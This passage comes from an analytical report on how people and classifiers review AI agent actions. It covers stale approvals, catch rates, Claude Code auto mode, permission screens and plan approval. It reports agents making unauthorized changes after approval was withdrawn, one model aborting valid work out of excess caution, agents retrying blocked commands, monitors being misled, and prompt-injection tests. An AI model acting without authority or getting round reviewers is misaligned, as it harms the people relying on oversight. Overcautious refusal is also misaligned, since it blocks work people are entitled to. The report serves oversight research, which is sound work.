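The final check would rarely matter if agents reliably noticed that an approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using five models on 18 tasks that make permanent changes in local services. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for checking the status. The services did not enforce the rule in these runs.

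The table shows how often the agents completed the task with an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests. They blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so its answered runs don't represent all the tasks equally.

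The results without a signal partly reflect missing information, because an agent could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes with its ordinary tools. It could not learn of a withdrawn approval, for instance, so any completion of that task was unauthorized. Among the 14 discoverable changes, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 tasks without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable did so in 6 of 11 answered cases.

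A notice made a large difference, even for the weaker models. In 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, Qwen had sent the write together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. In 22 pairs of Qwen runs where the notice came in time and the earlier steps were identical, unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3.

The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in none. Fable checked it in 13 of its 27 answered runs. Newer models may check more often, but the owner can still withdraw approval after the agent's last check.

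A separate test showed each model whether a record was still valid and explicitly asked it to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 invalid records. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only 4 but also aborted all 54 valid ones because it required a further check that the test did not allow. Relying on a model's caution can therefore also block legitimate work.

Santos-Grueiro also followed agents on OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, as they fixed old bugs in a Python library, tested the changes and published the result to production. The agents had instructions to publish to a separately approved staging area if they lost approval for production. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet together had 12 runs in each condition.

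| Condition | Published to production | Published only to staging | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval intact, protected | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdrawn without a signal, protected | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Withdrawn with a notice, protected | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Withdrawn without a signal, approval not checked | 12, all unauthorized | 0 | 0 |

None of the three models checked the status before its first attempt to publish, although the instructions named a command for doing so. After the refusal, they found the permitted alternative in 11 of 12 runs. A refusal therefore need not end the task, which is a good sign for enforcement at the write, but the instructions had already specified what to do. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they failed to finish the task.

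The code passed its tests in all 12 unauthorized publications, so a test of the software alone would have counted them as successes. The same problem occurred on three shop tasks from τ-bench, whose scorer compares only the final database. Santos-Grueiro added an approval to each task and withdrew it just before the first change. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma made the unauthorized change in all of their 12 runs combined, and Qwen made it in one of three. The scorer gave these 13 runs full credit.

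## How often people catch a harmful request

A payment can satisfy the complete rule even if Ana approved it without reading the card. The protection then depends on her catch rate, the share of harmful requests she refuses. Anthropic published the largest experiment on catch rates in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that labels each tool call as allowed or blocked) replaces most permission prompts.

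### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

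Of the testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

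Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. The 5.2% is based on only six refusals, but it suggests that people had trouble with the same commands as the classifier.

The confirmation rule would not have stopped the other 910. Each tester was presumably entitled to approve the command, saw its exact text, and approved it moments before it would have run. A monitor would have found a fresh, unused and uncancelled confirmation in each case.

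Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, refusing about 17% early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same throughout.

### Weaknesses of the tester study

With more than a thousand testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The artificial setting matters more and could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in real work is often harder to recognize.

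Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether everyone has the same small chance of noticing a harmful request or a small group of people read every prompt. The difference matters for a firm with a single approver. If Ana had an independent 13.6% chance of catching each harmful request, she would have a 52% chance of stopping at least one of five. If instead about one person in seven always reads the prompt and the others never do, most such firms have an approver who would stop none of the five.

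The drop from 17% to 5% could come from differences between testers as well as from approval fatigue. Suppose that slow, careful testers catch 30% of dangerous commands, quick ones catch 4%, and nobody's attention declines. If the two groups are equally common among those who saw the planted command early, the early catch rate is 17%. Slow testers rarely reach 50 prompts. If they make up only 4% of those who saw the command late, the late catch rate is 5%. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose the position of the planted command, so the size of this effect is unknown. Some real decline is still likely, since other evidence also suggests it.

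The most serious omission in Anthropic's account of the study is how often the testers and the classifier wrongly refused safe commands. This matters because a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), reports both wrongly refused safe commands and missed harmful ones for the version of the classifier in use in March.

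| Test of the March classifier | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Dangerous actions that agents had really attempted | 52 | allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | allowed 5.7% |

The classifier raised few false alarms, and a reviewer could not match both of its error rates just by refusing often. But with only 52 cases, the true share of missed actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had caught some of them without a classifier.

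In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, when a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's recorded history. In other cases, it relied on an earlier approval of a similar action. In terms of the confirmation rule, the classifier bound the consent to the wrong action, much as the naive rule does when it lets an approval for S17 cover a payment to S22.

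In the March post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. In August, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The tester study therefore compares the classifier with a typical reviewer, and Anthropic does not present it as a comparison with a careful one.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It was defending a change to its product and, in the same article, promoted auto mode as a way to get more work done. Anthropic describes the experiment in a few paragraphs and doesn't list the planted commands or say how much programming experience the testers had.

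Willison, an outside commentator, found the main result believable but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also asked for independent confirmation of the article's claim about prompt injection, the planting of malicious instructions in content that an agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 such attacks, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode or other safeguards, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test mostly shows the models' own resistance to these attacks rather than the classifier's effect.

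Nobody appears to have repeated the tester study so far.

### Tests with frequent harmful requests

Independent researchers have found much higher catch rates in other settings. The largest data set comes from a browser game in which the player approves or denies a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzes more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from the game. In two smaller experiments, by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, people supervised simulated agents doing office work and everyday errands.

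| Test | Harmful requests | Caught | Safe or required requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Wauters, browser game | about 34% | about 66% | no overall figure |

In the three tests with high catch rates, at least a third of the requests were harmful. Harmful requests are much rarer in real use, and someone who has just approved two hundred harmless ones has little reason to expect the next to be harmful. The table cannot prove that frequency explains the gap in catch rates, though, because the tests also had different participants and different definitions of harmful.

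The harmful requests in Yan's study were actions beyond the user's task, and some would not have hurt anybody. Of the 34 participants who decided on each action separately, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were traveling. Leaving out the phone call raises the catch rate from about 60% to 68%. Yan excluded people who work in the software industry, so these participants are more like Ana than like a programmer.

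In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the 20 participants who saw the plain prompt were given only a short description of the action. They took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision and approved 66 of 120 harmful requests. In many of the harmful cases, the problem lay in earlier steps that the prompt did not mention, so more time would have helped them little.

Wauters breaks down the missed threats by type.

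| Type of command | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Add a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contact an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Access beyond the task | Print the user's cloud credentials | 35.0% |

The first row is the most useful comparison with Anthropic's study. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, while the paid testers missed 86.4% of clearly dangerous ones. The people and the commands were different, but such a large gap suggests that many of the testers could have recognized the danger if they had been looking for it. The players had been warned to expect threats. Ana, who might see one fraudulent invoice a year, is in a situation more like the testers'.

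Looking for threats led players in the game to block harmless requests too, including 45% of those to clear a project's build folder and 59% of those to use a company's internal package server. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. If Ana were similarly suspicious in her job, she would block legitimate payments to suppliers.

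The share of missed threats also rose toward the end of the game. Wauters grouped players by the number of commands they completed and found the rise in every group, so a mix of quick and slow players cannot fully explain it. But players were also running out of time, and we can learn little about fatigue over a working day from a game of about ten decisions. The players also chose to take part, and some came from a discussion on a technology forum.

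### What approval rates reveal

Companies can measure approval rates much more easily than catch rates. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Many users may well click without reading, as Anthropic infers from this, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it.

Suppose Ana gets 1,000 requests, one of them is harmful, and she approves every safe one. Her approval rate is 99.9% if she catches the harmful request and 100% if she misses it, so a perfect reviewer and one who approves everything differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

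More generally, let h be the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of safe requests that she approves, and c her catch rate. Her approval rate is

(1 − h)s + h(1 − c)

Raising c from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by h. With h = 0.001 and s = 0.97, the rate is 97.0% if she misses every harmful request and 96.9% if she catches them all. Either way, nearly all the requests she refuses are harmless, and she may refuse them because the agent chose a clumsy method or asked at a bad time. Similarly, the rise from 93% to 97% doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful. Catching fewer harmful requests could explain the whole rise only if at least 4% of all requests were harmful.

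Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People who click through permission requests evidently do push back on plans. But part of this gap would remain even if users read both with equal care, because a user may reject a plan simply because another approach seems better, and a plan leaves far more room for disagreement than a single command that lists a folder.

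To measure Ana's catch rate, a firm therefore has to know which requests were harmful. It can find out afterwards from the damage, or it can plant test requests, as Anthropic did.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic tried to measure the damage directly, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change to a local file and 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

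In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

The comparison's advantage over the tester study is that it covers real work with real consequences. But nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and in March Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for the tasks where a mistake reaches severity 7. The sessions may also differ in other ways. For instance, auto mode allows longer unattended runs, which give an agent more opportunities to do harm, so adjusting for run length would favor auto mode.

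Another problem is that both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. In the invented example below, serious harm is equally common in both modes.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

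Auto mode could look safer without being safer if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in that mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or what share of all sessions they made up, so readers cannot rule this out. It also doesn't explain how the grading model treated actions that users had not asked for but knowingly approved at the prompt. Such actions could account for some of the harm in manual sessions.

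In about one in sixteen of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the approval prompts and the people answering them did not prevent serious harm that the user had not asked for.

### Why people miss harmful requests

Researchers described this problem long before people had agents to supervise. As Hossain and colleagues summarize this work, Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell had found that people accept a consent dialog by rule of thumb if it looks like familiar boilerplate, with little regard for its content.

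A large field study of browser security warnings by Akhawe and Felt in 2013 had more hopeful results. The effectiveness of a warning depended strongly on its design, and a well-designed one could change what people did. Agent permission prompts are at a disadvantage, however, because a browser shows a security warning when it detects a possible problem, while an agent's software asks for permission because an action belongs to a certain class, and the action is nearly always fine. The prompt for a harmful payment therefore looks like the prompts for harmless ones.

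In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle these prompts and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file a request names | 31.8% |
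| I look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These figures probably overstate how carefully people read permission requests. People often misjudge their own attention, and those who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care more about the subject than others do. Even so, fewer than half of respondents said they read requests carefully. This is not entirely consistent with another answer in the survey, where 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions.

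Of the respondents, 76.6% check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Focusing on requests that seem dangerous is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when a harmful request resembles a routine one. Such a reviewer would give little attention to a payment of 480 euros to a regular supplier, even if someone had replaced the supplier's account on file the day before.

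Interview participants gave several reasons for checking requests less carefully. One was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and said there was no way to go through them all. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of an agent meant to save time. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of a preference. So software that turns repeated approvals into a standing rule could record a decision the user never made.

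Reports of damage suggest that missing reviews are a larger problem than careless ones. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents that lost, corrupted or leaked files, or could have. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed the labels.

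Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. No one decided whether to allow the harmful action in these cases, so a catch rate does not apply to them. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. The two groups overlap, and most reports also involve a mistake by the model or a gap in the software's other safeguards.

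The collection is useful for identifying the ways review fails, but these counts do not measure how often it fails. A user who refuses a harmful command has little reason to report it, so the collection contains almost no successful reviews.

Some prompts were too complicated to understand. When a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file, the approval prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. Other prompts were short but just as uninformative. Approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code setup.py contains, which even a perfectly attentive reviewer could not judge from the prompt alone.

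The browser game included the same trap. Its most frequently missed threat was "npm run analyze", which runs a script that the project defines. This time, the log directly above the prompt, a few lines from the button, showed that the script sent a report to an outside server. Wauters found that players still approved the command 64.7% of the time. They missed three commands of this type in 52.5% of cases, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run outside code.

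Zhong and colleagues found that 83% of users noticed the damage as soon as it appeared in their files, based on the reports of harm and demonstrated attacks that include this detail. The true share is probably lower, because people who never notice a loss do not report it. By the time users saw the damage, it was too late to prevent it by withholding approval. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not recover some or all of what the agent had destroyed or exposed.

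## Interfaces and policies meant to improve review

Even a careful reviewer can't recognize a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful, and few people stay careful through hundreds of prompts. Designers have tried including more information in each prompt, asking for approval less often, asking about whole plans instead of single actions, and having another model do most of the reviewing.

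### A card that states the consequence

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better card helps. They assigned 80 volunteers to four screens, and each person reviewed 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them harmful.

- The plain screen had only a short description of the action.
- A second screen added the exact arguments of the call.
- A third also had the user's original restriction and a log of all earlier events in time order.
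- The ledger screen had the same facts as the log, arranged around what the action would do.

In the invoice example, the agent proposes to send report.csv to an auditor who may receive "summary totals only". The ledger screen displays this restriction word for word at the top. Directly above the buttons, it displays a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. The screen does not label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction. The reviewer can also open the events on which the statement is based.

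| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers refused harmful requests 30.8 percentage points more often with the ledger than with the plain screen, but refused safe requests only 5.8 points more often, so they did not simply become more suspicious.

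Most of the gain came from the added facts. Rearranging them reduced approvals of harmful requests from 39 to 29 out of 120, a drop of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may not have affected approvals. The evidence that it saves time is a little stronger, with a difference of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

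The ledger did not help when the harm depended on a link across several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a chain of several files.

All the statements on the ledger screen were correct in this study. In a separate test, the monitor behind the screen failed to flag 11 of 80 cumulative violations, and a reviewer might have seen a reassuring card for some of them. Hossain and colleagues propose testing wrong or incomplete statements next.

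Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry about such cards in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether a web agent's finished answers were correct, each using an ordinary log for some tasks and a new screen for others. The new screen listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with each requirement marked as met, unknown or contradicted.

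| | Ordinary log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when the person found the error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when the person missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new screen but were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a false claim that a requirement was met received a green check mark. With only twelve people, all three differences are uncertain, and the interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes zero.

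The ledger avoids part of this problem because its monitor records tool events and never uses the agent's description of them. Its users' confidence also matched their results better. Their Brier score (the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.143, compared with 0.164 for the log and 0.210 for the plain screen. Some of this improvement may reflect the larger number of correct decisions.

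A firm shouldn't rely on reviewers' confidence to identify weak reviews. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents and found that their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at detecting defects varied widely. Participants ran tests and inspected output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect.

The better card, the ledger, also takes longer to review. Suppose Ana reviews 1,000 requests and one is harmful. Based on the median times, the ledger would take her 4.7 hours longer than the plain screen. It would raise her chance of stopping the harmful request by 31 percentage points, but she would also refuse about 58 more safe ones. The extra work would save about 150 euros on average if the harmful request were for 480 euros, and about 2,800 if it were for 9,000. The ledger is therefore better suited to large payments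 than to routine ones. These rates come from a test where half the requests were harmful, and Ana would probably catch a smaller share if harmful requests were rare.

### Standing rules that mostly say "ask"

In August 2026, Yan tested whether setting rules in advance protects people better. Before a simulated day with an agent, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Another 34 participants decided on every action separately. Seven of the day's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's task.

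| | Every action separately | Own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing the rules | 142.1 s | 128.8 s |

The rules reduced both the number of prompts and the protection. After adjustment, participants with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The time saved could easily be due to chance. Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment, but the gap was larger in the earlier sample, at 25.0 points.

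The three choices affect the formal rule in different ways. "Allow" is a confirmation of a whole set of actions, like the patterns described earlier. "Ask" confirms nothing and leaves each action to a later prompt. "Never" is a prohibition that no approval can override. For a set N of forbidden actions, it is

G ∀k ∀a (a ∈ N → ¬act(k, a))

A monitor can enforce this without anyone's attention at the time. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The table shows what happened to the 245 actions that went beyond the task.

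| Rule | Actions covered | Executed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

People had approved 133 of the 148 actions that went through. All the private-information actions in the test went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything the task required. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for that category, and 23 chose "ask". They could not know in advance which actions would come up, and a broad prohibition can also block necessary actions, as "never" rules did in the other categories, where they blocked 11 actions that the task required.

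Participants with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among those who decided on every action. Part of the gap could arise because the most cautious people chose "never" and so received no prompt. But even if participants would have refused every action that didn't reach them as a prompt, the rate would be 54.3% (133 of 245), still above 40.3%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't establish the reason.

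Participants' earlier intentions also predicted their later decisions poorly. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the test that the agent should never take a particular action, but then received a prompt about it under an "ask" rule. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

Rules about consequences also require software to work out what each tool can do. Yan built a model-based classifier for this and simulated "never" rules on 120 real tools. The classifier missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. The user study used fixed, checked labels, so its results do not include these errors.

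Many products create standing rules through an "always allow" button, which appears when the user wants to get on with the work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that these clicks keep widening the set of permitted actions. Only two of the products offered any way to narrow it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared them with five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

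A narrower rule could still spare users some approvals. Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the software could propose an "allow" rule for that recipient only. The user would have to confirm the rule, and messages to anyone new would still need approval.

### Approving a whole plan

A system can also ask less often by presenting the agent's plan for a single confirmation. Wang and colleagues found this approach in ACE, a research design, and Devin, a commercial coding agent. A plan shows the user how the steps fit together, which a series of single prompts hides. For example, it would show the nine 1,000-euro payments to S22 together. As noted earlier, Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests.

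Wang and colleagues describe the drawback as a loss of detail. Suppose Ana approves the plan "Read this month's supplier invoices, pay those with a delivery note, and send the auditor a summary."

| What the plan leaves open | Clause of the rule it weakens |
|---|---|
| Which suppliers receive how much | Binding |
| What the summary contains | Approved effect |
| How many payments the agent makes | Single use |
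| Whether the last payment follows in an hour or a week | Freshness window |
| Which steps a corrected invoice affects | Cancellation |

An approved plan restricts the agent only if some program enforces it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a setup in which one component writes a plan and another carries it out, but nothing forces the second to follow the plan. The paper calls a mismatch between the plan and its execution the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". An agent may also faithfully follow a plan that doesn't suit the task.

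If every step is already an exact call, plan approval fits the complete rule without change. The software gives each step its own identifier and writes a separate confirmation for each when Ana approves the plan. The monitor can then check every payment as before, but the freshness window must be long enough to cover the last step.

For a step whose details are still unknown, the confirmation can cover a set of actions Pᵢ instead. The binding condition for step i is then

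G ∀a (act(kᵢ, a) → O ∃u (confirm(u, kᵢ, Pᵢ) ∧ a ∈ Pᵢ))

The identifier still limits the agent to one action for that step. If Pᵢ is "one payment of up to 500 euros to S17", Ana has given up little control. But if it is "whatever the invoices require", the monitor cannot determine whether a payment fits, and a person or model has to interpret the plan. The agent could instead read the invoices first and then ask Ana to approve the exact payments. She would have to make a second decision, but she would see the real amounts.

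A sensible plan can also make people trust a bad result. Before building their final screen, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing an agent's finished work, again with twelve people. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognized only 39.1% of the incorrect answers as incorrect, compared with 65.2% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist may have had easier tasks, since the tasks differed between designs. But many participants who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

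*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people who edited an agent's plan before the agent carried it out step by step. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, being involved in planning did not help users trust the agent to the right degree. There is little evidence on how often people catch a harmful step in a plan, which a firm would need to know.

Devin adds a second checkpoint, where the user reviews the resulting code changes before they enter the project. This works well for code because the changes can wait for review after the agent makes them, unlike a payment to the wrong account.

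### How auto mode decides

Every product in the survey by Wang and colleagues still kept people involved in security decisions as of April 2026. In August, auto mode became the default in Claude Code. Anthropic describes how it handles a tool call:

1. Software lets the call through if it belongs to a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as reading files, or if one of the user's narrower "allow" rules covers it.
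2. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later.
3. For everything else, a classifier makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. In the March tests, this stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls.
4. If the fast stage objects, the classifier reasons about the call before it decides. This reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

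According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the user's "deny" and "ask" rules apply first and still block the action or bring up a prompt.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This prevents the agent from arguing for its action and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. It also means the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is meant to block this because the user never named that job, which could belong to someone else.

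If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program, while a person might see only a short prompt such as "python3 setup.py". The classifier would probably still miss the changed bank account for S17, because the user asked for the payment, the call matches the request, and the new account number would appear only in a tool's output.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic cases. After improvements, the classifier's miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7%.

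### When the decision returns to a person

When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user interface, it stops the process instead.

This arrangement helps when an agent keeps pushing against a limit, but not when the classifier misses a harmful call, because an allowed call never reaches the user. Retries could also add to the misses. Suppose an agent tries three versions of a harmful command, each with an independent 11% chance of passing. The chance that at least one gets through before the third block is about 30%. In practice, the attempts would resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

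OpenAI's coding agent has a similar feature, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In their example of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the agent's sandbox and would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model denied 7 of the 720, after which the agent found another way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behavior. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they do not expect such systems to give deterministic guarantees.

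Sending more cases to people would not necessarily improve review. In a third group of Yan's study, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to participants, including all 7 that went beyond the task. The 44 participants in this group still approved those 7 actions 46.1% of the time, although most of the prompts they saw now warranted refusal. The prompts did not indicate that a model had selected them, and a clear warning might have helped.

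If Claude Code had asked the testers in Anthropic's study about the commands that the classifier blocked, and they had answered the same way, the share stopped would have fallen from 89% to 13%.

### A separate event for automated approval

OpenAI's documentation calls its feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay in place. The confirmation rule, however, depends on who reviews the action. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the classifier as reviewing actions "instead of you". If the software recorded the classifier's decision as confirm(ana, k1, a), the log would contain an approval that Ana never gave.

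The classifier's decision therefore needs its own event, cleared(c, k, a), where c is the model and version that made it. Write person(k, a) for the whole condition that the complete rule puts on an action, with its approver, time limit, single use and cancellations. Write machine(k, a) for the same condition with cleared(c, k, a) in place of the person's confirmation and c in place of u. The firm then lists c among the approvers for the actions it may clear. A firm that accepts both kinds of approval can use

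G ∀k ∀a (act(k, a) → person(k, a) ∨ (machine(k, a) ∧ ¬reserved(a)))

where reserved(a) means that only a person may approve a. Suppose the firm reserves payments over 1,000 euros.

| Trace | Complete rule | Rule with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Ana confirms 480 euros to S17, the system pays | satisfied | satisfied |
| The classifier clears 480 euros to S17, the system pays | violated | satisfied |
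| The classifier clears 9,000 euros to S22, the system pays | violated | violated |
| Nobody approves, the system pays | violated | violated |

If the firm reserves no actions, the new rule no longer requires human confirmation, because a run in which no person approves anything can satisfy it. In Claude Code, an explicit "ask" rule can implement reserved(a) because it triggers a prompt in every mode. The firm must also exempt the calls that auto mode allows without review, since they produce neither event.

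Some prompts in Claude Code offer the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". One click approves a command and hands over most later decisions to the classifier. The trace should record the approval and the mode switch as two events, because only the approval confirms a particular action.

### Comparing the remedies

The figures in this table come from different tests, so only rows from the same study allow a direct comparison.

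| Approach | Harmful or unrequested actions stopped | Safe or required actions refused | Time | Clause it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s per decision | none |
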